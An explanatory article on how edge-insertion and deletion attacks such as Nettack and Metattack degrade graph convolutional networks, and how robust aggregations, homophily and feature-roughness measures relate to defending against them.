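# Feature smoothness, homophily and the robustness of graph neural networks: can high-order graph filters resist structural attacks?

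## Graphs, neighbour averaging and structural attacks

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data made up of items, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. Its most common task is node classification, such as sorting the papers in a citation network by subject or the customers of an online shop by type. Most graph neural networks are message-passing neural networks, which update the numbers that describe a node by combining them with the numbers that describe its neighbours. The standard one, the graph convolutional network (GCN), takes a weighted average over each node and its neighbours. This works well when neighbours resemble each other, but it makes the model vulnerable to anyone who can add or remove edges, because the edges determine which nodes are averaged.

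Since 2018, researchers have published many such attacks and many defences against them. Some defences use nodes beyond the immediate neighbours. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring High-Order Structure for Robust Graph Structure Learning*, argued that a few altered edges change only a small fraction of the longer paths through a graph. If so, the powers of the adjacency matrix, which record those paths, could help undo the damage.

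### Classifying nodes from a few labels

Research on robustness often uses three small networks: Cora, Citeseer and Polblogs. In Cora and Citeseer, the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations with their direction ignored, and a paper's class is its subject. Each paper's feature vector records which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in it. Polblogs consists of political blogs and the links between them. Its nodes fall into two classes and have no features.

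| | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Nodes | 2,708 | 3,327 | 1,222 |
| Edges | 5,429 | 4,732 | 16,714 |
| Features per node | 1,433 | 3,703 | none |

These counts come from Yang and colleagues. Other papers use smaller versions under the same name. For example, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) uses only the largest connected component of Citeseer, which has 2,110 nodes and 3,757 edges. The networks also differ in density, with an average of four neighbours for a Cora paper and about 27 for a blog.

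The learner receives class labels for a small share of the nodes and has to infer the rest. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016), which introduced the GCN, used 20 labelled papers per class, which for Cora means 140 out of 2,708. The features and citations of the other papers are also available during training, but their labels are not. Robustness studies often use more labels. For example, Yang and colleagues trained on a random 10% of the nodes, validated on another 10% and tested on the other 80%.

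With 20 labels per class, the GCN classified 81.5% of the test papers correctly on Cora and 70.3% on Citeseer. A neural network that used the same features without the graph reached 55.1% and 46.5%. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (Luan, Hua and colleagues, 2024) later reported smaller gaps with tuned hyperparameters, of 87.8% against 76.4% on Cora and 81.4% against 76.3% on Citeseer. The size of the gap matters for robustness because a defender can always discard the edges. If an attack lowers the GCN's accuracy by more than the gap, a classifier that ignores the graph does better.

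### From the adjacency matrix to the GCN

The adjacency matrix A of a graph with N nodes is an N × N table in which Aᵢⱼ = 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and 0 otherwise. The sum of row i is the degree dᵢ, the number of neighbours of node i. Kipf and Welling add a self-loop to every node, an edge from the node to itself, so that a node's own features count in its average. This gives Ã = A + I, where I is the identity matrix, and raises every degree by one, to d̃ᵢ = dᵢ + 1. Scaling by the degrees then yields the normalised adjacency matrix Â:

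Âᵢⱼ = Ãᵢⱼ / √(d̃ᵢ d̃ⱼ)

The scaling keeps all eigenvalues of Â between −1 and 1, so that repeated multiplication by Â cannot make the numbers explode. If X is the matrix whose rows are the nodes' feature vectors, the product ÂX replaces each row by a weighted combination of that row and its neighbours' rows. ("Average" is a slightly loose word for this, as the weights in a row need not add up to exactly one.) The two-layer GCN performs the operation twice:

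Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W⁽⁰⁾ ) · W⁽¹⁾ )

The network applies the formula from the inside outwards. It first averages the features over neighbours, and the weight matrix W⁽⁰⁾ condenses them into fewer hidden features (16 in Kipf and Welling's experiments on citation networks). ReLU then sets negative values to zero. The second Â averages over neighbours again, W⁽¹⁾ turns the result into one score per class, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities, which form the rows of Z. Training adjusts the two weight matrices by gradient descent until the probabilities fit the known labels.

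Because Â occurs twice, each prediction depends on nodes up to two steps away. Kipf and Welling also tried versions with up to ten layers, and two or three layers gave the best results on the citation networks.

### Homophily and feature roughness

Homophily is the tendency of connected nodes to share a class. The usual measure is h, the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class. An edge between nodes of different classes is called heterophilous. Luan and colleagues list h = 0.81 for Cora and 0.74 for Citeseer. They also warn that h can be misleadingly high when one class is much larger than the others, because most edges then fall inside that class by chance.

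A second measure, feature roughness, needs no labels. It is the squared difference between the feature vectors at the two ends of an edge, averaged over all edges. Much of the literature calls it "feature smoothness", although a larger value means a less smooth graph. When Yang and colleagues write that attacks increase smoothness, they mean that neighbours become less alike.

A six-node graph illustrates both measures. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, belong to one class and each have a single feature, +1. Nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another triangle, belong to the opposite class and each have the feature −1. A seventh edge joins nodes 3 and 4. Six of the seven edges connect nodes of the same class, so h = 6/7, or about 0.86. The squared feature difference is 0 on those six edges and 2² = 4 on the edge between the triangles, so the roughness is 4/7 per edge, or about 0.57.

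Papers usually write roughness with the graph Laplacian L = D − A, where D is the diagonal matrix of degrees, and here a factor of 2 often goes missing. The correct identity is

Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = 2 tr(XᵀLX)

where xᵢ is the feature vector of node i and tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The double sum runs over ordered pairs and so meets every edge twice, once from each end, while the trace counts it once. For the two triangles the sum is 8 and the trace is 4. Luan and colleagues include the factor; Kipf and Welling, and Yang and colleagues, set the two expressions equal without it. The divisor varies as well. Yang and colleagues divide by the number of ones in Ã in their definition (20 for the two triangles, self-loops included) and by the number of ones in A in their experiments (14). Depending on the choice, the same little graph has a "smoothness" of 4/7, 2/7, 2/5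 or 1/5. None of this affects a comparison between a clean and an attacked graph under one formula, but values from different papers are not comparable until one has checked the formula.

Polblogs raises a different problem because it has no node features. For such graphs, Kipf and Welling use the identity matrix as X, which gives each node one feature that no other node shares. The squared difference across every edge is then 2, so the roughness of Polblogs is 2 both before and after an attack. A defence that relies on feature differences therefore cannot distinguish the edges an attacker adds from the original ones.

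### Graph frequencies and low-pass filters

Roughness is a single number for the whole graph. The eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian I − Â give a finer description by splitting the features into parts that vary little across edges and parts that vary a lot. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every node, and its eigenvalue, which lies between 0 and 2, measures how strongly those numbers change across edges, after an adjustment for degree. Researchers call the eigenvalues graph frequencies, by analogy with sound. Any column of features is a weighted sum of eigenvectors, and the graph Fourier transform computes the weights.

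For the two triangles, the frequencies are 0, 0.14, 0.83, 1, 1 and 1.19. The eigenvector at 0.14 is, up to scale, (1, 1, 0.67, −0.67, −1, −1). It nearly matches the class pattern, since it is positive on one triangle and negative on the other, though smaller in magnitude at the two nodes where they meet. The feature column (1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1) has 97% of its squared length at this frequency and the remaining 3% at 1.19. This is typical of homophilous graphs, in which few edges connect different classes, so the information about class is mainly at low frequencies.

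Multiplying by Â scales the component at frequency μ by 1 − μ. In the example, the component at 0.14 keeps 86% of its size, while the one at 1.19 shrinks to 19% and changes sign. After a second multiplication, they have 74% and 4% of their original sizes. An operation that rescales frequency components like this is called a graph filter, and its frequency response is the function that gives the scaling factor for each frequency, here 1 − μ. A low-pass filter keeps the components that vary little across edges and shrinks those that vary a lot.

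Multiplication by Â is mostly low-pass, but the factor 1 − μ grows again in absolute value as μ rises from 1 towards 2. Luan and colleagues point out that frequency 2 occurs only if a connected component of the graph is bipartite, meaning that its nodes split into two groups with edges only between the groups. They also note that self-loops strengthen the low-pass effect.

Most filters in use are polynomials in Â. High-order filters are those that contain Â² or higher powers, and they combine features from nodes several steps apart.

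### What an attacker can change

A structural attack inserts or deletes edges to cause wrong predictions. An attacker has many more possible edges to insert than existing edges to delete. Cora, for example, has about 3.67 million pairs of nodes but only 5,429 edges, so possible insertions outnumber possible deletions by several hundred to one.

A poisoning attack alters the graph before the model is trained on it, while an evasion attack alters the graph that an already trained model uses to make predictions. Zügner and colleagues consider evasion less realistic for node classification, because the nodes to be classified are already part of the training graph and an operator would normally retrain the model when the graph changes.

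An attacker may aim to change the prediction for a single node or to lower accuracy across the whole graph. For attacks on a single node, Zügner and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which alter the target itself, from influencer attacks, which alter only other nodes. Influencer attacks can change the target's prediction without touching its edges because each prediction also depends on the neighbours' neighbours.

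Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model and the data. A grey-box attacker has the graph and the training labels but not the model, so it usually trains a surrogate model and attacks that instead, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) describes. An adaptive attacker optimises the changes against the defended model itself.

Three methods supply most of the attacks in the experiments on robustness.

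Nettack, by Zügner and colleagues, attacks one node at a time. Its surrogate is a GCN without the ReLU, which reduces the class scores to Â²XW. For every permitted edge, it computes how far the target's highest wrong-class score would exceed its correct-class score if the edge were flipped (added if absent, deleted if present). It makes the most damaging flip and repeats the search until the budget is reached. It can also alter features in the same way.

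Metattack poisons the graph before training to lower accuracy across all nodes. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) treat the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter and backpropagate through all the training steps to find the gradient of the final loss with respect to each matrix entry. The method flips the edge with the highest gradient-based score, then repeats the process. Because the attacker lacks the test labels, the loss uses either the labels of the training nodes or labels predicted by the surrogate model.

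Projected-gradient attacks optimise all edge flips together instead of searching for them one at a time. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) give every possible flip a value between 0 and 1. They update these values by gradient steps, and after each step project them back so that their sum stays within the budget. They then treat the final values as probabilities, sample several sets of flips and keep the most harmful set within the budget. One version of the attack holds the model's weights fixed, and another alternates attack steps with retraining.

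The budget is the number of changes an attacker can make. Targeted attacks are allowed a handful of flips per node. Yang and colleagues use one to five, on targets with more than ten neighbours. For attacks on the whole graph, the budget is a percentage of the edges, typically from 5% to 25%, or about 270 to 1,360 flips on Cora. Some authors count changed entries of A instead, so each flip of an undirected edge counts twice.

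To keep their changes unnoticeable, Nettack and Metattack require the degree distribution to stay almost the same. Zügner and colleagues set the threshold so strictly that two samples from the same distribution would fail the test 95% of the time. But the condition covers only degrees, and it is hard to see how a change to a quarter of all edges would go unnoticed in practice.

Structural attacks can succeed with small budgets. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) allowed a single change per target on Cora. Six published attacks, including Nettack and a projected-gradient attack, made a GCN misclassify between 26% and 33% of the targets it had previously classified correctly. A simple baseline that chose edges by degree and features, without gradients, had a success rate of 13% to 15%. The targets were deliberately chosen to mix easy and hard cases,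 so these figures are not estimates for Cora as a whole. Nodes with many neighbours were harder to attack. For attacks on the whole graph, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) reported that Metattack could reduce GCNs' performance below that of a simple baseline that ignores the edges.

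## How averaging over neighbours lets added edges change a prediction

A GCN layer moves each node's features towards those of its neighbours. This removes noise and makes the node easier to classify when the neighbours belong to its own class, but it moves the node towards the wrong class when an attacker chose some of them.

### Averaging as denoising

Suppose the observed features S are a noisy version of some unknown features that vary little across edges. One way to estimate the unknown features is to look for a matrix F that stays close to S and has low roughness:

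minimise ‖F − S‖² + c · tr(FᵀLF)

The constant c > 0 sets how much smoothness counts against closeness. L is here the normalised Laplacian I − Â, so the trace measures roughness after an adjustment for degree. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View on Graph Neural Networks as Graph Signal Denoising*, proved that the averaging in a GCN layer is a single step of gradient descent on this objective. The descent starts at F = S, where the first term has zero gradient and the second has gradient 2cLS. A step of size b therefore gives

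S − 2bcLS = (1 − 2bc)S + 2bcÂS

When b = 1/(2c), the first part vanishes and leaves ÂS, which is what the GCN computes, where S is the features after multiplication by the layer's weight matrix. A two-layer GCN takes one such step per layer, each time on new features.

*Revisiting Graph Neural Networks* (NT and Maehara, 2019) reaches the same connection through graph frequencies. For c = 1, the exact minimiser scales the component at frequency μ by 1/(1 + μ), and the GCN's factor 1 − μ is the first-order approximation to this. The approximation is close at low frequencies but becomes less accurate as μ increases. In the graph of two triangles, the exact factor is 0.88 and the GCN's is 0.86 at frequency 0.14, but at frequency 1.19 they are 0.46 and −0.19.

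The step cannot raise the degree-adjusted roughness, because it multiplies each component's contribution by (1 − μ)², which is at most 1 for frequencies μ between 0 and 2. Replacing each feature in the two triangles with the plain mean over the node and its neighbours shows the effect. Nodes 3 and 4, where the triangles meet, move from +1 and −1 to +0.5 and −0.5, and the other four stay where they are. The roughness falls from 4/7 to 2/7 per edge.

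This objective allows for errors in the features but treats every edge as correct, whereas a structural attack leaves the features unchanged and makes some of the edges false. Fu, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Graph Neural Networks from Graph Signal Denoising Perspectives*, also interpreted graph convolution as denoising the features. They interpreted graph attention, in which the network learns a weight for each edge, as denoising the edge weights. A GCN does not denoise its edge weights, which depend only on node degrees.

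### What a node gains from similar neighbours

Averaging over neighbours reduces noise in the same way as averaging repeated measurements. Suppose each node's feature is +1 or −1, depending on its class, plus independent noise with standard deviation 1. A classifier that uses only the sign of a node's own feature is wrong 16% of the time. Averaging n nodes from the same class reduces the noise's standard deviation to 1/√n. A Cora paper has four neighbours on average. If they all share its class, averaging their features with its own gives n = 5, which lowers the noise to 0.45 and the error rate to about 1%.

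The gain shrinks quickly when some neighbours come from the other class. With one such node among the five, the expected mean is 0.6 and the error rate is 9%. With two, the expected mean is 0.2 and the error rate is 33%, twice that of a classifier that doesn't use the neighbours.

NT and Maehara proved a more general version. After one multiplication by the adjacency matrix (scaled so that each row sums to one), the error in the estimated features consists of a bias, which stays small if the true features have low frequency, and the remaining noise, which typically falls with the square root of the degree. To test whether the useful information is at low frequencies, they rebuilt the features of the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed from the lowest frequencies only and trained a neural network on them without the graph. Accuracy tended to peak when they used no more than the lowest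 fifth of the spectrum, and on Cora adding higher frequencies only reduced it.

*How Powerful is Implicit Denoising in Graph Neural Networks* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2022) derives a bound on the noise that remains after averaging. The bound is lowest when a filter spreads its weight evenly over many nodes, and isolated nodes gain nothing from averaging. Like NT and Maehara, the paper assumes that noise is independent from node to node and zero on average, so errors point in different directions and cancel. An attacker can pick neighbours whose features all point the same way, so averaging does not cancel them.

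### A worked attack

Take a target with feature +1 and three neighbours that also have +1. With the self-loop, the layer averages four values, and their mean is 1. The attacker now connects the target to *a* nodes with feature −1. The mean becomes

(4 − a) / (4 + a)

It reaches zero at a = 4 and turns negative at a = 5, where a classifier that predicts the class from the sign makes an error. Yang and colleagues likewise describe a heterophilous edge as moving the aggregated feature towards the features of another class.

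For a target with d neighbours, the tie comes at d + 1 insertions. A node with 19 like-minded neighbours therefore withstands twenty insertions:

| Inserted neighbours | Mean, target with 3 neighbours | Mean, target with 19 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 5 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| 20 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 21 | −0.68 | −0.02 |

Five added edges shift the average over the larger neighbourhood about as much as one shifts the average over the smaller, so low-degree nodes are the easiest to attack when the number of changes per target is fixed. High-degree nodes lose most of their advantage if the number of changes allowed grows with degree, as in some of the experiments below.

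Deletions do much less in this example. Removing one of the three neighbours with value +1 leaves the mean at 1. A deletion moves the average only if the neighbourhood is already mixed. For example, a target with four values of +1 and two of −1 has a mean of 0.33, and an attacker must delete two of the +1 values to bring it to zero.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) measured this difference in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*. They trained a two-layer GCN and tried every possible change of a single edge at every node. Inserting one edge could change the predicted class of 79.6% of the nodes on Cora and 84.7% on Citeseer. Deleting one edge could do so for about 14% on either network, and only at nodes where an insertion could also change the prediction. The insertion figures are far above the 26% to 33% that Ngo and colleagues reported for published attacks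 with one change. An exhaustive search against the model itself, with no requirement to stay unnoticed, should find more vulnerable nodes, but the experiments also differ in their targets and set-up.

They are also far higher than the formula suggests. Chen and colleagues mention a node of degree 12 that was misclassified after a single edge was added, although its entire two-step neighbourhood belonged to its own class. By the formula, it should have withstood a dozen insertions. The formula overestimates robustness because it gives every node a feature of the same size. In a trained network, some nodes lie much further than others along the direction that separates two classes, and the attacker can choose among all of them. In the small example, adding one neighbour with the value −6 lowers the target's mean from 1 to −0.4.

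The GCN's weights also help the attacker a little. A neighbour j enters the sum with weight 1/√(d̃ᵢd̃ⱼ), so one with d̃ = 3 counts twice as much as one with d̃ = 12. This is consistent with Zügner and Günnemann's observation that Metattack had a slight tendency to pick low-degree nodes.

### Breakdown points, medians and medoids

Robust statistics measures this kind of sensitivity with the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of an estimator's inputs that an adversary must control to move its output arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is one half for the median but only 1/n for the mean of n values, the lowest possible, because one sufficiently extreme value is enough to move the mean arbitrarily far.

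Chen and colleagues replaced the GCN's weighted mean with a median, taken separately for each feature. They also tried a trimmed mean, which discards the lowest and highest 45% of the values and averages the rest. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed. On Cora it was 86.6% for the GCN, 87.0% for the median and 87.2% for the trimmed mean. To measure robustness, they ran Nettack on 1,000 randomly selected test nodes with one to five changes each and summed the accuracies, weighted by the number of changes, for a maximum score of 15. When Nettack changed the target's own edges on Cora, the GCN scored 2.05 and the median 4.59. The median more than doubled the score, but its weighted accuracy was still only 31%. Nettack chooses its edges against a linearised GCN, so the attack was not adapted to the median.

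In the worked example, the median fails at the same insertion as the mean, because the median of four values of +1 and five of −1 is −1. Before that point, the median stays at 1 through the first three insertions, while the mean drops to 0.14. The median also does not depend on the size of an outlier, so the single neighbour with the value −6 does not change it.

Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, started from the medoid, the input point with the smallest total distance to all the others. Picking one point is awkward for gradient-based training, so their Soft Medoid takes a weighted average in which point i has a weight proportional to

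exp( −(1/T) Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖ )

The temperature T controls how sharply the weights favour central points. As T approaches zero the result is the medoid, and as T grows it approaches the mean.

A simple case shows why outliers lose their influence. Suppose m clean points coincide and *a* inserted points lie together at distance p from them. The total distance to all other points is ap for each clean point and mp for each inserted point, so the weight of an inserted point relative to a clean one is exp(−(m − a)p/T). If clean points are in the majority, this ratio shrinks exponentially as p grows, while the inserted value grows only in proportion to p, so their product goes to zero. In the worked example with T = 1, the Soft Medoid is at 0.82 after three insertions. After five it is at −0.80, much worse than the mean's −0.11, because the inserted nodes now outnumber the clean ones, making the clean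 ones the outliers.

Geisler and colleagues proved that the breakdown point tends to one half for every finite T, but in their experiments a high breakdown point alone added little robustness. They measured robustness with certificates, which are proofs that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction, and added up the share of nodes with correct and certified predictions over many budgets. On Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers related to Cora, a GCN scored 1.84. A GCN with a Soft Medoid at T = 50 scored only 1.86, although its breakdown point is the best possible and the GCN's is the worst. The breakdown point concerns infinitely distant outliers, but an attacker who adds edges can only use existing nodes, and at realistic distances a Soft Medoid with T = 50 is practically a mean.

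Lower temperatures worked better when combined with a diffusion step that links each node to others several steps away. The score rose to 4.31 at T = 1, with the same accuracy as the GCN (82.3%), and to 5.60 at T = 0.2, with an accuracy of 77.0%. Diffusion without the Soft Medoid scored only 1.98. The diffusion step was added because a robust estimator has little data at a node with two or three neighbours, where a couple of added edges can make up half of the inputs. Insertions remained difficult to certify against. The average number of added edges that could be certified per correctly classified node rose from 0.25 to 0.89.

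*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) introduced a successor, the Soft Median. It weights each neighbour by its distance to the feature-wise median and so avoids comparing all pairs of neighbours. Its breakdown point also tends to one half.

### Averages, edges or learned weights

These experiments show that replacing the mean helps. They do not settle whether the mean is the main weakness, since a median still relies on the edges to decide which nodes it sees. A comparison with a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that classifies each node from its own features, separates the two. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, attacked trained models on Cora-ML with a projected-gradient method that they adapted to each defence. The budget is a percentage of the target's degree, and the entries are accuracies on the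 targets in per cent:

| Model | No attack | 20% | 50% | 100% | 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, no edges | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| GCN | 82.7 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 81.3 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Soft Median | 80.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.7 |
| RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 |

Using the edges adds about ten points to the GCN's accuracy on the clean graph, but the GCN loses four times that much at the smallest attack budget. The Soft Median does far better, so the choice of average matters. But it only matches the MLP at a budget of 20% of the degree and falls below it from 50% on. Between 100% and 150%, where inserted neighbours can outnumber the original ones, the Soft Median's accuracy drops from 46.7% to 8.0%.

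Hou and colleagues explain why a median loses accuracy well before that point. The mean minimises squared distances, so an outlier's pull grows with its distance. A median minimises absolute distances, so near and far neighbours pull equally, but every inserted neighbour still adds another pull in the same direction. If the clean values are 0.2, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.8, their median is 1.0. Inserting values of −1 one by one moves it to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the fourth insertion makes it negative. Their model, RUNG, uses a penalty that stops growing beyond a threshold, so an edge between sufficiently different nodes has no pull. It stays within about three points of the MLP even at 200%, though the results varied by up to ten points between data splits.

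Jaccard-GCN keeps the mean but discards edges between nodes with dissimilar features before training. In Chen and colleagues' test with Nettack, it scored 3.89 on Cora, compared with 2.05 for the GCN and 4.59 for the median. Against the adaptive attack it is hardly better than the GCN, because its filter is fixed and uses the original features, so an attacker who knows about it can choose edges that pass. RUNG recomputes the feature differences in every layer, and Hou and colleagues found that attacks on it had to use edges with small differences, which do less harm. This evidence suggests that most of the weakness under direct attack comes from accepting every edge, and that the mean makes it worse by reducing the number of edges an attacker needs.

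Poisoning can also change predictions through the weights. If a training node with the label +1 has five inserted neighbours, its averaged feature is −0.11, and training will fit the weights to that misleading pair. Zügner and Günnemann separated the two effects on Cora-ML after Metattack had changed 25% of the edges. A model with weights trained on the clean graph reached an accuracy of 0.85 on the clean graph and 0.83 on the poisoned one. A model with weights trained on the poisoned graph reached only 0.52 on the clean graph. Almost all of the damage was therefore in the weights, and averaging over the altered edges at prediction time lowered accuracy by only two points.

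Averaging can do harm even when the weights are sound. Metattack optimises the loss after training, so it does not search for edges that would hurt a fixed model. When Hou and colleagues attacked the predictions of a trained GCN on the same network, changing 20% of the edges lowered its accuracy from 85.0% to 60.9%, below the MLP's 65.0%. Poisoning can push a GCN below a features-only model with fewer changes. In Zügner and Günnemann's experiment on Citeseer, changing 5% of the edges was enough to make the GCN less accurate than a logistic regression on the features.

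An MLP is an imperfect standard for robustness, however, because it also ignores edges that carry real information. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) addresses this with synthetic graphs, whose classes, edges and features are generated by a known random process. The best possible classifier for such a graph uses the edges, so enough edge changes will alter its prediction. When a model keeps its prediction beyond that point, the paper calls this over-robustness and measures it as a share of the model's total robustness.

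In the worked example, suppose that the two classes are equally large, that edges are four times as likely within a class as between classes, and that each feature is ±1 plus noise with standard deviation 1. If the neighbours' classes are known, each neighbour shifts the target's log-odds by ln 4, or 1.39, towards its own class, and the target's own feature of +1 contributes 2 towards the correct class. With three neighbours from the correct class and four inserted from the other, the evidence still favours the correct class by 0.61. A fifth inserted neighbour changes this to −0.77, so the ideal classifier misclassifies the target after the same number of insertions as the simple mean. However, this classifier is ideal only if the edges came from the process that generated the graph. A false citation does not change what a paper is about, so a defender who suspects tampering has reason to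 give the edges less weight than the ideal classifier does.

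## What effective attacks do to homophily and feature roughness

To give false edges less weight, a defender has to tell them apart from genuine ones. On homophilous graphs, the edges that attackers add mostly join nodes of different classes, which usually have different features, so attacks should lower homophily and raise feature roughness. Researchers have proved this under strong assumptions and observed it for the standard attacks. It is less certain that a defender can rely on it, because an attacker can also choose edges that barely change either measure.

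### Which edits do harm

*How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2022) analyses an attack that changes a single edge to target one node in a simplified graph. The graph has C classes, and a node's features depend only on its class. The entry for its own class is p + (1 − p)/C and every other entry is (1 − p)/C, so p sets how strongly the features indicate the class. A fraction h of each node's neighbours share its class, the rest are split evenly among the other classes, and all nodes near the training nodes have the same degree d. The model is a two-layer GCN that aggregates with unweighted means and has no ReLU, and the edge is changed after training.

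Their first theorem covers graphs with h of at least 1/C, the value expected if edges were independent of class and all classes were equally large. An edit to such a graph can increase the attacker's objective only if it makes the graph more heterophilous, by adding an edge between nodes of different classes or removing one between nodes of the same class. Edits to the target's own edges do more harm than edits further away. The theorem assumes that the model correctly classifies the node at the other end of the changed edge.

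The features are so regular that the proof can write down weights that fit the training labels perfectly. It then changes one edge, keeps the weights fixed and recalculates the target's scores. Rearranged, the result is that a new neighbour of degree dₐ changes the target's score for the neighbour's class, relative to the other classes, by an amount with the same sign as

1/(d + 1) + (1 + dₐq)/(dₐ + 1), where q = (Ch − 1)/(C − 1)

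The first term comes from the neighbour's own features. The second comes from the average over the neighbour and its neighbours, which the second layer passes on to the target. The quantity q is 1 if all neighbours share a node's class, 0 if h = 1/C, and negative if h is below 1/C. When q is zero or positive, the whole sum is positive, so a new neighbour always pulls the target towards the neighbour's class, and only neighbours from other classes can do harm.

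On a heterophilous graph, q is negative, and the surroundings of a well-connected neighbour can outweigh its own features. For example, in a two-class graph with h = 0.1, q is −0.8. If a target with ten neighbours gains a new neighbour of degree 1, the sum is 0.19, and the target moves towards that neighbour's class. If the new neighbour has degree 9, the sum is −0.53, and the target moves away from its class. Linking the target to a well-connected member of its own class therefore does harm, even though it raises the graph's homophily.

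The second theorem of Zhu and colleagues states when this reversal occurs. The target needs more than C − 2 neighbours, the new neighbour needs a degree of at least (d + 2)(C − 1)/(d − C + 2), and h must lie below a limit that depends on both degrees and is always less than 1/C. These conditions are hard to meet. In one graph from their experiments, with five classes, h = 0.134 and an average degree of about five, the limit exceeds h only for targets with at least 12 neighbours, however high the degree of the new neighbour.

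As a simplification, the proof keeps dividing by the old number of neighbours after the edit, so in the theorems, deleting a neighbour from the target's class does exactly as much harm as adding one from another class. With a true mean, deleting one of several identical neighbours changes nothing, as in the worked attack above.

### What Nettack changed

To test the theorems, Zhu and colleagues let Nettack make one change per target on five graphs. Besides three citation networks, they used FB100, a Facebook friendship network, and a sample of Snap Patents, a network of patents. They counted the effective attacks on nodes that a GCN had classified correctly:

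| Graph | Classes | h | Effective attacks | Insertions | More heterophilous by true class | More heterophilous by predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 0.804 | 150 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Pubmed | 3 | 0.802 | 153 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Citeseer | 6 | 0.736 | 121 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FB100 | 2 | 0.531 | 112 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Snap | 5 | 0.134 | 51 | 100% | 64.7% | 100% |

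Of the 587 attacks, 586 added an edge and one deleted an edge. On the citation networks, every attack made the graph more heterophilous, as the first theorem predicts. The preference for insertions fits the true mean better than the version of the mean used in the proof, but it may also reflect that the attacker had far more edges to insert than to delete.

On FB100 and Snap, a large share of the added edges joined nodes with the same true class. In these cases, the GCN had misclassified the added neighbour, so the edge still joined nodes with different predicted classes. This is not very surprising, since the GCN classified only 54% of the test nodes correctly on FB100 and 27% on Snap, and Nettack uses a surrogate model of the same kind. Almost all the added neighbours had a degree of 1 or 2, and none had a degree above 5, so the reversal for high-degree neighbours had no visible effect.

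The distinction between true and predicted classes matters to a defender. About 35% of the effective attacks on Snap joined nodes with the same true class, compared with only 13% of the original edges. Adding many of these attack edges would therefore raise h, and a defender who took a fall in homophily as the sign of an attack would be checking for the wrong change.

The theorem also does not imply that every heterophilous edge does harm. Zhu and colleagues note that many edits lower homophily without changing any prediction.

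### From homophily to roughness

Yang and colleagues translate the result into roughness. They use the same features, so the squared difference between two nodes is 0 if they share a class and 2p² if they do not. If a fraction h of a node's neighbours share its class, then the average squared difference between the node and its neighbours, its local roughness, is

s = (1 − h) · 2p²

Adding one heterophilous edge to a node with d̃ neighbours, itself included, gives

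s′ = (1 − h · d̃/(d̃ + 1)) · 2p²

which exceeds s by 2p² · h/(d̃ + 1). Deleting one homophilous edge gives

s′ = (1 − h) · d̃/(d̃ − 1) · 2p²

which exceeds s by 2p² · (1 − h)/(d̃ − 1). This is their Proposition 1: both edits increase local roughness. For a node with d̃ = 5 and h = 0.8, the insertion raises it from 0.40p² to 0.67p² and the deletion to 0.50p².

In the deletion case, local roughness strictly increases only if h is below 1. If all of a node's neighbours share its class, its local roughness is zero both before and after the deletion. The proof omits this condition and concludes that the increase is always strict.

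More importantly, the proposition describes how certain edits change roughness but doesn't show which edits an attacker makes. For that, Yang and colleagues cite an earlier version of the work by Zhu and colleagues, so they rely on its assumptions, including that a node's features reveal its class exactly. In a real citation network, two papers on the same subject may share few words, and linked papers on different subjects may have similar vocabularies.

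The graph of two triangles starts with h = 6/7 and a roughness of 4/7. Adding a second edge between the triangles, say from node 1 to node 5, lowers h to 6/8 and raises the roughness to 1. Deleting the edge between nodes 1 and 2 instead lowers h to 5/6 and raises the roughness to 4/6, but only because the average now includes fewer smooth edges. The local roughness of nodes 1 and 2 stays at zero, since all their neighbours belong to their own class.

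Yang and colleagues also attacked several of their datasets at different perturbation rates, and roughness rose with the rate. This agrees with the proposition, but random edges would have a similar effect. On a graph with seven equally large classes, about six in seven random edges are heterophilous. At that rate, adding 25% more edges to Cora at random would lower its h from 0.81 to about 0.68, while adding the same number of heterophilous edges would lower it to 0.65. A rise in roughness can therefore reveal added edges, but it is a poor measure of how much damage they do.

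### Comparing neighbourhoods instead of nodes

On heterophilous graphs, connected nodes normally differ, so roughness is a poor guide to which edges are false. *Universally Robust Graph Neural Networks by Preserving Neighbor Similarity* (Zhu and Ai, 2024) studied attacks on such graphs, including Chameleon and Squirrel, two networks of Wikipedia pages. On Squirrel, the attacks lowered accuracy while raising homophily (h).

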